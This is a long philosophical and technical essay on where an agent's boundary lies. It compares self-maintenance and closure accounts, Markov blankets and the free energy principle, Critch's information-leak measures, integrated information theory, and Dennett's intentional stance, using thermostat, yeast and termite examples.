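Their own account starts with seven processes: eating and digesting, carrying glucose in the blood, taking it into cells, breaking it down for energy, storing it as glycogen, releasing it from glycogen, and making it from other substances. The gut, blood vessels, liver cells and various enzymes direct these processes and all need the energy that glucose supplies, so they help to maintain themselves and one another.

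This network copes with small changes unaided. As glycogen builds up in a muscle, for example, it slows the reactions that make more of it. Bich, Mossio and Soto don't call this regulation, because the amounts of the chemicals do all the work. Regulation in their sense needs a further layer of parts that respond to particular conditions and change how the first layer operates. When blood sugar rises, it works like this:

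1. Glucose enters the beta cells of the pancreas, which convert it into the energy-carrying molecule ATP.
2. The extra ATP closes potassium channels in the cell membrane, which changes the voltage across it.
3. The change in voltage opens other channels, and calcium flows in.
4. The calcium sets off the release of insulin that the cell had already made and stored.
5. The insulin alters transporters and enzymes in muscle, fat and liver, so that they take up and store more glucose.

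The cell makes insulin in advance, so it can release it without waiting to produce it. This partial independence lets the regulating layer act on the first layer without simply following it. A third layer acts on the second, as when food in the gut affects how much insulin the pancreas releases.

Their best evidence against the simple loop concerns glucagon. Glucagon raises blood sugar, so high blood sugar ought to reduce its release. But high blood sugar can also stimulate the cells that release glucagon, and in a healthy pancreas insulin from the neighbouring beta cells inhibits them. In type 1 diabetes the beta cells die, and glucagon rises even though blood sugar is already too high.

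This shows that the simple diagram is incomplete, but feedback may still be the right idea, because someone could add an arrow from the beta cells to their neighbours. Bich, Mossio and Soto offer diagrams and a method rather than equations, so we can't yet tell whether closure would predict blood sugar better than a larger feedback model.

Closure has a clearer advantage in explaining variation. In studies using continuous monitoring, some people with normal results on standard tests spent a significant part of their time at prediabetic or diabetic glucose levels. If steady glucose is only a means of staying alive, there needn't be one correct range for everyone at all times.

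Requiring an agent to maintain itself also seems to settle which parts of the feedback loop belong to the body. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a glucose sensor and a pump that releases insulin when they need it. The loop runs through the pump as it once ran through the beta cells. The requirement would exclude the pump because a factory built it, whereas the body built and maintained the beta cells.

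But the wearer charges and refills the pump, which she can do only because it keeps her alive. If charging and refilling count as upkeep, the pump is part of her after all. By the same reasoning, a termite mound is part of the colony that repairs it. Requiring a system to make its parts from raw materials would still include the mound, but it would exclude a transplanted kidney, which grew in someone else. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether an agent includes its tools and the surroundings that repeatedly depend on it.

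### The candle and the bacterium

The philosopher Mark Bickhard compared bacteria with candle flames, which also maintain themselves. A flame's heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns into vapour that burns. The hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air. We could even map Barandiaran and Egbert's regions for a flame. Under a glass jar, it starts to fail, but it recovers if we lift the jar in time and goes out if we wait too long.

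Conditions can help or hinder a flame's survival, but a flame can't switch to another way of burning when air runs short. A bacterium, by contrast, stops swimming straight and turns when it is heading towards less sugar.

*Regulation in ecological systems* reports five marks by which Bich and colleagues recognise regulation of this second kind. The system makes its own regulator, which works partly independently of what it regulates. A specific change triggers the regulator, which then switches the system to a different way of working that copes with the change.

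The bacterium has all five marks. A flame has no regulator, and neither does Daisyworld, since its temperature depends only on how many daisies of each kind grow and die. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does have a regulator, a circuit that switches it between cleaning and recharging, but the robot didn't make that circuit.

Defenders of closure have a second way to exclude the flame. According to *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism*, they also require an organism to have distinct parts in different places and to generate some of those parts itself. A candle flame has a wick but did not generate it, since a candle maker put it there.

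The two accounts disagree about what can count as a regulator. Barandiaran and colleagues say that adaptive changes must come from the system as a whole, because a subsystem with a fixed rule of its own acts on the rest like an outside force. Bich and colleagues say that regulation requires a semi-independent subsystem of this kind. The example of the pancreas suggests that Bich and colleagues are right, because the body builds and feeds the pancreas and so regulates itself through it.

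That also partly answers a criticism by the philosophers James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who argue that particular parts, such as neurons or genes, always control what an organism does, and never the organism as a whole. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, is sympathetic to closure but sees a trade-off. If organisms aim only to maintain a stable organisation, we can explain their goals with ordinary causes, but we leave out development. A tadpole that becomes a frog doesn't preserve its organisation as a tadpole. If we say that regulation guides such changes too, we cover more of biology, but the goal becomes harder to describe in physical terms.

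Some animals also act in ways that kill them. A Pacific salmon swims hundreds of miles upriver to spawn and then dies. It looks as much like an agent as any other fish, even though its journey kills it instead of maintaining it. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, count the relation between agency and evolution among the challenges for views that tie agency to self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer. They require an action to maintain only some of the system's processes, and they allow that habits and other patterns of behaviour can maintain themselves and set their own norms. This works for a smoker, because each cigarette helps maintain a habit that harms his lungs. It is less convincing for the salmon, whose journey maintains a line of descent. If we call that line the agent, the agent extends far beyond the fish.

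### Bodies inside bodies

A liver cell maintains its own membrane and enzymes. The liver's cells, vessels and connective tissue maintain one another, and so do the organs of the body. In a termite colony, the workers feed the queen and the queen lays the eggs that become workers. If closure makes an individual, then the cell, the liver, the body and the colony are all individuals.

Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, and expect most natural agents to contain several levels of self-maintenance, one inside another. That is reasonable for a cell and a body, which maintain different things. But it means that closure doesn't determine a single number of agents in a dog. Potter and Mitchell treat their criteria for agency as matters of degree, so one could say that the dog is more of an agent than its liver. But that would require a way to combine the degrees, and they don't offer one.

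Microbes that live in other organisms pose a different problem. Human gut bacteria digest food that we can't and make some of our vitamins, and we keep them warm and fed. Each helps maintain the other, so by closure they seem to be part of us. Yet mice raised without microbes can survive in sterile cages on a suitable diet. Whether the bacteria are necessary depends on where the animal lives and what it eats.

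The French philosopher Thomas Pradeu proposed using the immune system to decide what belongs to an organism. On his account, an organism consists of closely interacting parts that its immune system monitors and tolerates, whether or not they share its genes. Gut bacteria that the immune system leaves in place are part of the person, and bacteria that it attacks are not. Biologists can test this in a laboratory, and it explains why the same bacterium can be part of the body in the gut but an invader in the blood.

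The criterion has awkward results too. A pregnant woman's immune system normally tolerates the foetus, which would make the foetus part of her. The immune system also fails to attack many tumours, and in autoimmune disease it attacks the body's own healthy cells. Pradeu's supporters can accept the first two results, since a tumour is arguably part of the patient. The third is harder to accept, because few people would say that someone's joints stop being part of her when she develops rheumatoid arthritis. The criterion also can't be applied to anything without an immune system, so although it makes the boundaries of organisms more precise, we can't use it to decide which other things are agents.

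Companies are one such case. Barandiaran and colleagues mean their definition to apply beyond biology, and some philosophers use it to ask which groups of people are agents. In a bakery, wages bring the bakers to work, the bakers make bread, and selling the bread pays the wages. Each activity would stop without the others, and the bakery can outlast every person who works there. It also adjusts to keep going, for example by raising prices when flour becomes expensive. Six strangers at a bus stop have no activities that sustain them as a group, and the group breaks up when the bus comes.

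This is a sensible way to tell a company from a crowd, but it draws the company's boundary in an odd place. The customers' buying depends on the bakery and keeps it in business, so under the definition it is as much a part of the network as the baking. Being able to buy bread elsewhere doesn't set the customers apart, because the bakers could also work elsewhere.

### Must a robot repair itself?

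If agents have to maintain themselves, thermostats aren't agents, and neither are robots that people build, charge and repair. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) accept this conclusion in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. They argue that a machine whose designer has fully specified what it is has no part in making itself, so it can only follow the laws in its design, however flexibly it behaves. They judged the robots of the time far from autonomous in this sense.

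This view allows for artificial agents. An engineer could set up conditions in which a system forms and then sustains itself. The system might not need a metabolism, because its patterns of behaviour could maintain themselves instead.

Functionalists hold that agency depends on how a system's inputs, internal states and actions relate to one another, so they don't think an agent must maintain itself. In their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. That includes thermostats and nearly every robot. Barandiaran and colleagues object that definitions like this rely on words such as "perceive" and "act", which are no clearer than "agent".

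A functionalist can answer by imagining a hospital that gradually replaces a patient's organs with machines its staff maintain, while tiny devices take over the repair of her brain cells. She no longer keeps herself alive, but she still argues with her doctors and plans her holidays. It would be strange to say that she stopped being an agent when the staff switched on the last device. Defenders of self-maintenance could say that her habits and plans still sustain one another. This may be true, but they would then have to consider whether a robot's learned habits could do the same.

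Functionalists have the stronger case that something can be an agent without maintaining itself, but self-maintenance can help us tell where an agent ends. If two robots behave identically except that one orders and fits its own spare parts, what that robot repairs is some evidence of what belongs to it. We would have to ask the manufacturer what belongs to the other robot.

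## Can a statistical boundary pick out the agent?

A termite colony or an unfamiliar microbe has no manufacturer who could tell us where it ends. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate a system's boundary from how its variables affect one another, without first deciding what kind of thing the system is. The best-known method uses a labour-saving tool from statistics.

### What a Markov blanket is

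Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. The *Markov blanket* of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes it conditionally independent of the rest of the model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

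Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate the idea with a burglar alarm. In a version with six variables, a burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house. Movement sets off the alarm, and so can a surge in the electricity supply. A neighbour called Gloria phones the owner if she hears the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of:

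- its direct causes, the burglar and the cat
- its direct effect, the alarm
- the other direct cause of that effect, the power surge

That leaves only Gloria's call outside. If we already know whether the alarm went off, we learn nothing more from her call about whether anything moved.

The power surge belongs to the blanket even though surges don't make anything move, because it affects what we can infer from the alarm. Suppose that movement and surges each happen on one night in ten, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm. If the alarm has gone off, the probability that something moved is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53 per cent. If we then learn that there was a surge, the probability drops to 10 per cent, and if we learn that there wasn't, it rises to 100 per cent. A blanket is a list of what we need to know to predict something. The definition doesn't require it to be a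 surface, so a surge that started miles away can still be part of it.

### From staying alive to making guesses

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made blankets part of a theory of living things, the *free energy principle*. He calls the variables inside a blanket *internal states* and those outside it *external states*. He divides the blanket into *sensory states*, which external states affect directly, and *active states*, which external states don't affect directly. Active states usually affect external states.

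In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark connects this with homeostasis. Like Ashby, he ties survival to keeping certain quantities within limits, so a living thing keeps returning to a small share of the states we can imagine. We can measure how improbable a state is by its *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p for a state of probability p. If the air beside a thermostat is warm 95 per cent of the time and cold the rest, warm air has a surprisal of 0.07 bits and cold air 4.3 bits, and the long-run average is 0.29 bits. If the air were cold half the time, the average would be 1 bit. Keeping a quantity within a narrow range therefore keeps average surprisal low.

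The principle then describes the system as guessing what causes its sensations. If y is a sensation, x is its hidden cause and q is the guess (a probability for each possible cause), the free energy is

F = D(q ‖ p(x | y)) − log₂ p(y)

D measures how far the guess is from the best one available, and the last term is the surprisal. Since D is never negative, F can't be lower than the surprisal.

Suppose a window is open a fifth of the time. The air by the strip is cold 80 per cent of the time when the window is open and 5 per cent when it is shut. Cold air then has a probability of 0.2 and a surprisal of 2.32 bits. If the air is cold and the guess is 50–50 between open and shut, F is 2.64 bits. Changing the guess to the correct probability, 80 per cent open, lowers F to 2.32 bits. No other guess can lower F further, but warming the air can, because warm air has a surprisal of only 0.32 bits.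 Friston calls this combination of guessing and acting *active inference*.

The internal states depend on the outside only through the Markov blanket, so each state of the blanket goes with a typical internal state and a typical external one. An observer can therefore treat the internal state as a guess about the external one, even if nothing in the system calculates that guess. Clark stresses that a bacterium can satisfy the free energy principle just by reacting to chemicals, without predicting anything. He also calls it a tautology that a living thing stays within the bounds it needs to go on living. That isn't a fault in itself, but it means that only the blanket can be used to find the boundary.

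### A membrane in a simulated soup

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston tried to show that blankets can form on their own. He simulated particles moving through a thick fluid, subject to short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces. A third of the particles couldn't exert electrochemical force on the others. When the simulation stopped, he recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, and took the eight most densely connected as the internal states. He then identified their blanket as in the alarm example. The sensory and active particles formed a shell around the eight, much like a cell membrane.

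Bruineberg and colleagues point out that when forces act only between near neighbours, the particles that separate a clump from the rest are bound to surround it. Friston also chose the number eight and decided to ignore the mechanical forces when working out which particles affected which. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different network. The simulation shows that a blanket can coincide with a physical skin in a crowded fluid, but not that we could have found the clump from the blanket, because Friston chose the clump first.

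We can apply his procedure to six of the variables in the heated room: cloud cover, the outdoor temperature, the guests, the air by the strip, the bend of the strip and the heater's output. (Pearl's diagrams don't allow loops, so this already stretches the original idea.) If the strip is the internal state, its blanket is the air and the heater. The air is sensory, because the weather and the guests affect it, and the heater is active. An engineer might well draw the same diagram.

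The outdoor temperature also has a blanket, made up of the clouds, the guests, the air and the heater. Only the thermostat's strip lies outside it. There are 63 ways to choose one or more of the six variables as internal, and 22 of them give a blanket with something outside it. That is fewer than the 128 candidates we had before, but this drawing is also smaller. Blankets alone give no reason to prefer the strip to the outdoor temperature as the agent.

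### Spectacles, caterpillars and a doctor's hammer

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue that the mind has a definite edge, which runs through the sense organs and the spinal cord. He found it unattractive to count Otto's notebook as part of Otto's mind, because two overlapping agents would then be centred on one body, one with the notebook and one without.

Clark accepts the overlap and thinks the blankets of living things pick out no unique or fixed boundary. When someone puts on spectacles, her brain works with evidence that arrives through them, but if she loses them, they become one more object she has to find. Our bodies also contain vast numbers of microbes, each with its own blanket, and we could draw a blanket round a spider or round the spider and its web. He says that which of these we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

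Clark's example of a moving boundary is the caterpillar. It crawls and eats leaves, whereas the butterfly flies and drinks nectar, so no single arrangement of Markov blankets lasts through the animal's life. If surviving meant preserving one arrangement, turning into a butterfly would count as dying. Clark concludes that the agent is the whole process, which builds one boundary after another. This fits the animal well, but we know which blankets to link only because we already know that the caterpillar and the butterfly are one insect.

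Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which belong to a model and help someone make inferences with it, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. In their view, the success of Pearl's mathematics does not support the claim that blankets are real boundaries, and writers on the free energy principle often treat the first kind of blanket as if it were the second.

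They test the idea on the reflex that makes a leg jerk when a doctor taps below the knee. Neurons in the spine can fire because of the tap, or because the patient's brain commands a kick. If we take the brain's command as the internal state, its blanket includes everything else that can make those neurons fire. So the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's sensory surface, for the same reason that the power surge belonged to the blanket of "movement".

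Rainer Spiegel, a physician, replied that a true knee-jerk doesn't involve the patient's intentions. If we remove them from the diagram, the spinal neurons are internal, the hammer is sensory, the movement is active and the puzzle disappears. He is right about the physiology, but he adds that the puzzle would return if we included hormones or blood salts, which also affect reflexes. His correction also supports the paper's other argument, that conditional independence depends on the model. We could add the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, then the nerve, then the chemicals at the last synapse, and each addition would move the blanket inwards. The blanket's location therefore depends on how much detail we include, which depends on our data and our question.

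A defender could say that the only blankets that matter are those around systems that minimise free energy, or that minimise it the most. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that this doesn't rule out many systems, because a steam engine with a Watt governor also fits the equations, and other researchers have applied them to the Earth's climate.

Another difficulty is the kind of evidence the method uses. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that Friston's definition is so flexible that it obscures the difference between watching a system and intervening in it. That difference matters because, as we saw earlier, a room warmed by a thermostat and a room warmed through a thin partition can have identical temperature records.

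### Is one boundary too much to ask for?

Mark Sprevak, in a commentary printed with the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, thinks they set the wrong standard. People, groups, nations, brain regions and cells can all count as agents from some point of view, and their boundaries cut across one another. He thinks we should ask what sort of agent we mean before asking where it ends. A theory may need extra assumptions to answer, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary or the boundary a mere convenience. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, also resist a sharp choice between treating the boundary as a useful fiction and treating it as real, and propose a continuum.

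Sprevak's point is fair for a cell inside a dog, since a theory doesn't need to rule out either as an agent. It helps less with the strip and heater, which would be the same sort of agent doing the same job whether or not the air was included.

### Pendulums and people

*Enactivists* hold that having a mind depends on the activity by which a living thing keeps itself going. The free energy principle also begins with survival, but Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the resemblance is misleading because the principle reduces survival to stability under disturbance, which a pendulum has too. The principle therefore can't distinguish a homeostatic mechanism from an agent that produces itself. Its supporters have to say either that talk of agents is only a convenient description, or that agents are everywhere, which she calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

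Her main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. It holds the voltage in the lines at 400 kilovolts, forecasts demand, and calls on a hydroelectric station in Snowdonia when millions of people make their morning coffee. It even needs the electricity it helps to supply. But if the power failed for a month, its transistors and copper wires would still be there and it could start again, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart and can't be restarted.

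Friston tried to exclude some non-living things. Clark quotes him as saying that a candle flame can't have a blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. But air also streams past a thermostat's strip, and we still treated the strip's temperature as a single lasting variable. Whether a flame has a blanket seems to depend on whether we describe it by its molecules or by quantities such as its heat.

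A discussion on an online forum reached the same point. One participant asked for an example of something that has homeostasis but isn't an active inference agent, and had expected a room with a thermostat and a heater to be one. But another participant had already said that such a room counts as an active inference agent. This is consistent with the view that thermostats are simple agents, but it only restates the starting assumption for someone who wanted the mathematics to decide whether they are, since anything that settles into a preferred range will pass. Nave's remedy is closure of constraints, which comes from the tradition of self-maintenance rather than the statistics of blankets.

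Another forum post, *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, raises the problem of agents that move. If our variables are the temperatures at fixed points in a house and garden, no fixed set of them picks out the dog, because the dog walks from one point to the next. A commenter replied that a blanket could be any variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, not just a fixed set of points in a diagram. But to construct a variable that follows the dog, we would already have to be able to find the dog. A criterion based on moving the system doesn't have this problem.

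### Blankets that leak

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposes a more careful definition of a boundary in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He wanted it to apply to cells, people and nations, and thought it might help with problems such as containing an AI system. He divides the state of the world into four parts: the *viscera* (V), the inside of a living system; the *active boundary* (A), through which the system acts; the *passive boundary* (P), through which it perceives; and the environment (E).

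Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. With a dash for the next moment, and I for mutual information as before, the two leaks are

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the extra information the environment gives about the system's next move once we know the system's present state, including what it perceives. Exfiltration is the influence of the inside on the outside that bypasses the active boundary.

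In the heated room, let V be the strip, A the heater and P the air beside the strip. Suppose the gas supply fails at random on one step in ten, and the heater comes on when the strip is bent and there is gas. When the strip is bent, knowing whether there is gas provides 0.47 bits of information about the heater. When the strip is straight, it provides none, because the heater stays off either way. If the strip is bent half the time, infiltration is about 0.23 bits a step. Adding the gas supply to the system could reduce infiltration, so the measure, unlike an all-or-nothing blanket, gives us a reason to include one thing and not another.

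Critch also requires the viscera and boundary to follow a *decision rule* together, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule must continue to describe the system well, which is possible only if the system's behaviour keeps its boundary fairly intact. He thinks this suits organisms better than Friston's principle does, because many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything, and they tend to last by preserving their ability to make decisions.

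The definition also allows an agent to open its boundary. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each lets the other in. If one opens up because its own decision rule led it to, Critch says that its boundary has been crossed but not violated.

As a way to find agents, though, the definition has the familiar problem that a rock satisfies it. A decision rule can be any function of the right form, including "stay as you are". A rock follows that rule almost perfectly, hardly anything leaks into it, and following the rule keeps it in one piece. Critch says he is defining living systems and avoids the word "agent", so he might add a condition to exclude the rock. He also starts with the division into four parts, so someone has to propose a division before the leaks can be used to judge it.

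### Keeping only the highest score

What we lack is a score that falls when we add something idle. *Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed to explain consciousness, has one. It rates a set of parts by how much its causal structure exceeds that of its pieces, and among overlapping sets it keeps only the one with the highest rating. The procedure is roughly this:

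1. Choose a set of variables, and hold everything outside it fixed.
2. Work out how the present state of the set limits its possible past and next states.
3. Cut the set in two by removing the influence of one part on the other, and see how much of that limiting power disappears.
4. Try every such cut. The loss from the least damaging one is the set's *integrated information*, Φ.
5. Do this for every set, and discard any set that overlaps a higher-scoring one.

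We can illustrate this with the heated room, using a simplified version that covers only the next state. Let the air be warm or cold, the strip straight or bent, and the heater on or off. At each step, the air determines the strip, the strip determines the heater, and the heater determines the air. If all combinations are equally likely, the present state provides 3 bits of information about the next one. Removing the air's influence on the strip leaves 2 bits. Each of the other cuts also removes 1 bit, so the loop scores 1.

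If we add a scratched rock, we can cut between the rock and the loop without losing anything, so the larger set scores zero. Adding a thousand rocks, which raised Krakauer's measure to 1,001 bits, also gives zero. So does adding the weather, because the weather affects the loop but the loop doesn't affect the weather. Of the 128 candidates, only the bare loop is left.

Requiring every part to affect every other gave the same result until the occupant started to move the lever and his employer joined in. The score does better here because it gives us a principled place to draw the boundary. Suppose the air affects the occupant's behaviour so weakly that the link carries only a tenth of a bit. Cutting that link loses only that much information, so a set that includes him can't score more than 0.1, and the loop without him still scores higher.

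It also puts the air inside the regulator, because the air is as necessary to the loop as the strip. Asking what the builder has to take in his van left the air out. The two methods measure different things, and neither shows that the other is wrong about the agent.

### The borders of a yeast cell's clock

*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applied the theory to a model of how fission yeast divides. The model has nine proteins, each present or absent. A protein appears if the proteins that promote it outweigh those that inhibit it, disappears if they are outweighed, and otherwise stays as it was. Three of the nine have slightly different thresholds or roles. From the right starting state, the network passes through nine states that match the phases of cell division. One protein, SK, sends signals but receives none,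 so it can't belong to an integrated set.

The other eight form 255 possible groups. With the network in its final state, only five groups had Φ above zero, and three were *local maxima*, meaning that they outscored similar groups:

| Group | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins | 0.431 |
| Three proteins: Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Those three and three others | 0.001 |

Some independent evidence suggests that the scores measure something real. Of the network's 512 possible states, 378 lead to the normal final state. Holding one protein fixed at its final value raises that number for only three proteins, the three in the middle row.

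Marshall and colleagues then compared the network with a stripped-down version that keeps only the connections needed to produce the same nine states. This version scores zero as a whole. Its largest integrated group has six proteins, and that group is a local maximum in only three of the eight states they could analyse. In the full network, all eight proteins together form a local maximum in all eight of those states. Two systems can therefore behave alike but have different borders, and a method based only on behaviour could not detect the difference.

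This is the most concrete success of any formal method here, but the model is small. It leaves out the cell membrane, so Marshall and colleagues couldn't test whether the calculated border falls where a biologist would put the edge of the cell. They say that in a larger model the membrane might even fall outside the border, as a helpful background condition. The borders also depend on the state of the network. If only SK is active, the eight proteins no longer form a whole, and the only local maximum is a group of six.

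### Why only the maximum?

Marshall and colleagues report all three groups as meaningful, though the smaller ones lie inside the larger. The full theory would keep only the group of eight, for a reason that comes from its account of consciousness. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains that the theory starts from *axioms* about what experience is like and derives matching requirements for anything physical that could have it. One axiom is that an experience is definite, meaning that it contains certain things and no others. If a brain and the same brain minus one neuron each had an experience, there would be two experiences where a person seems to have one.

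Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to keep only the highest-scoring candidate, but the reason concerns experience, which a regulator needn't have. Homeostasis doesn't imply that a liver cell stops regulating its salts because the dog around it has a higher score, or that the dog stops regulating its temperature if one of its organs scores higher. For homeostatic agents, the rule is a stipulation. It may still be useful for choosing between the dog and the dog without one hair, but then we would have to limit it to candidates that do the same regulating.

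The winner can also change with the formula. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) notes that the theory's supporters have refined the definition of integrated information over time, and updates it again. The choice of variables can change the winner too. The two unheated rooms that share a wall are integrated if we describe them by their temperatures, but they score zero if we use the average of those temperatures and the difference between them.

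The analysis also takes a lot of computation. Each variable can be outside the set, in the part that we cut off, or in the part that remains, so ten variables give 57,002 combinations of a set and a cut, and thirty give about 206 trillion. A full calculation must also consider every state of the variables, and thirty on-off variables have over a billion. Marshall and colleagues used an approximation even for eight proteins. They add that the analysis needs either an existing good model or extensive experiments on how each part responds to disturbances in the others. We rarely have either for an unfamiliar system, where we would most want the answer.

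### A boundary between levels

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, look for the agent's boundary in a different direction. They treat the body and its environment as a single physical system, which several agents can share. Each agent's own contribution is a higher level of organisation inside that system, with a law of its own. In outline,

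x(t+1) = p(x(t), error(x(t), c))

c(next) = P(c)

Here x is the physical state, and c is a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation for the physical level to satisfy. Feedback adjusts x to reduce the error, the difference between the two sides of the equation. The law P changes c, and so changes the feedback's goal. For Ohmura and colleagues, P plays the role of the "I" that starts an action.

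A thermostat with a clock roughly illustrates this. At eleven at night, the programme replaces "air equals 20" with "air equals 16", whatever the current temperature, and the heating then follows. Ohmura and colleagues would require more of a real agent, whose goals they think concern relations between things, not values on a scale that somebody else chose. But the example shows why they draw the important boundary between the programme and everything physical, rather than between the heater and the air.

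The proposal addresses what makes an action begin within the agent, a question that accounts based on blankets and Φ mostly leave out. It also makes sense of goals that change while the equipment stays the same. However, Ohmura and colleagues say explicitly that they take the distinction between a system and its surroundings as given and don't address how the system determines it. On their account, each programme in a block of flats with fifty programmable thermostats would have its own law, but we would still have to trace the wires to find out which heater, pipes and air go with which programme.

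## Is the boundary a fact about the system or a choice of the observer?

Each method for finding an agent's boundary has required someone to make a choice first. The builder with the van had to decide which kinds of house to consider, Friston chose how many particles to count as internal, and Ashby thought any system was a list of variables that an observer selects. We may not have found the right method yet, or there may be no observer-independent boundary to find, because whether something is an agent, and where it ends, depends partly on how we describe it.

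### What a thermostat believes

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. In the *design stance*, we assume it works as designed. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

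The intentional stance works on people, dogs, chess computers and thermostats. We can predict, for example, that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs.

The intentional stance might count everything as an agent. Dennett imagined treating the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett argued that we gain nothing from it, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose its beliefs to fit. With people and animals, the stance often gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

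Dennett's intentional stance seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is, since a good engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it. In reply, Dennett described Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares. But countless other finger movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't see this would be missing a real pattern. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

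The argument helps less with boundaries, because the strategy starts from an object we have already picked out. We can still try it on several candidates and compare the predictions. We can predict more if we include the occupant, who turns the lever down at bedtime, than if we consider only the strip and heater, but we gain nothing by supposing that the thermostat and the clouds together want something. Dennett accepted that one pattern being real doesn't rule out another, so the smaller and the larger system could both be real.

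Daniel Dennett granted the thermostat only about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even these aren't really about rooms, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye to detect shivering people, enough geography to predict cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, so an observer has less freedom in interpreting it. If he is right, the choice of description matters most for the simplest systems.

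*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers all those cases and only those. So saying that the animal wants food captures something a chemical explanation would miss. In a thermostat, the bending of its metal strip explains every case, so by this rule, saying that the thermostat wants something adds nothing.

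### Four things to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further than Dennett in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices about how to describe the system. They split the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed into four and argue that each requires a choice.

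An observer can sometimes choose where to draw an agent's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr, like Bateson, used the example of a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of what he is exploring. Computer programs raise the same problem. If a program learns using a neural network, we can call the whole network the agent or only its last few layers, and the agent's best strategy may depend on which we choose.

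Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes we include. A bird's wingbeat seems to come from the bird, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't cause its own fall. To decide harder cases, we need a causal model, and we have to choose its variables.

Goals are harder still, because we can describe almost anything as if it had one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of being seen as a rock. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome has a value of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so this goal fits every system. Researchers have to add a principle to exclude it, such as a preference for simple goals.

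Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A thermostat seems to adapt if we look at the heater, which comes on when the air cools, but not if we look at the rule it follows, which stays the same all winter. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof, and they leave it to later work to define a reference frame precisely and explain how to choose one. They make a good case that we can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet people who agree on the frame can't reasonably disagree about the speed, and physics has a rule for converting one figure into the other. Nobody has a similar rule for agency. Abel and colleagues also anticipate a simple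 objection to their argument about boundaries, that someone who draws a different boundary may just be talking about a different thing. They reply that their case rests on the other three conditions as well.

Some dependence on the observer's choice of model is harmless. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a man, Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his grass. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around the garden. The model leaves out what he can still do, so we don't have to conclude that his agency is a matter of opinion.

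### A model for every regulator

Another way to separate agents from thermostats would be to require an agent to have a model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, though their proof covered only regulators that aren't needlessly complicated. Researchers have since built many simple robots that do their tasks but in which no one has found a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every regulator, but it changes what it means to have a model.

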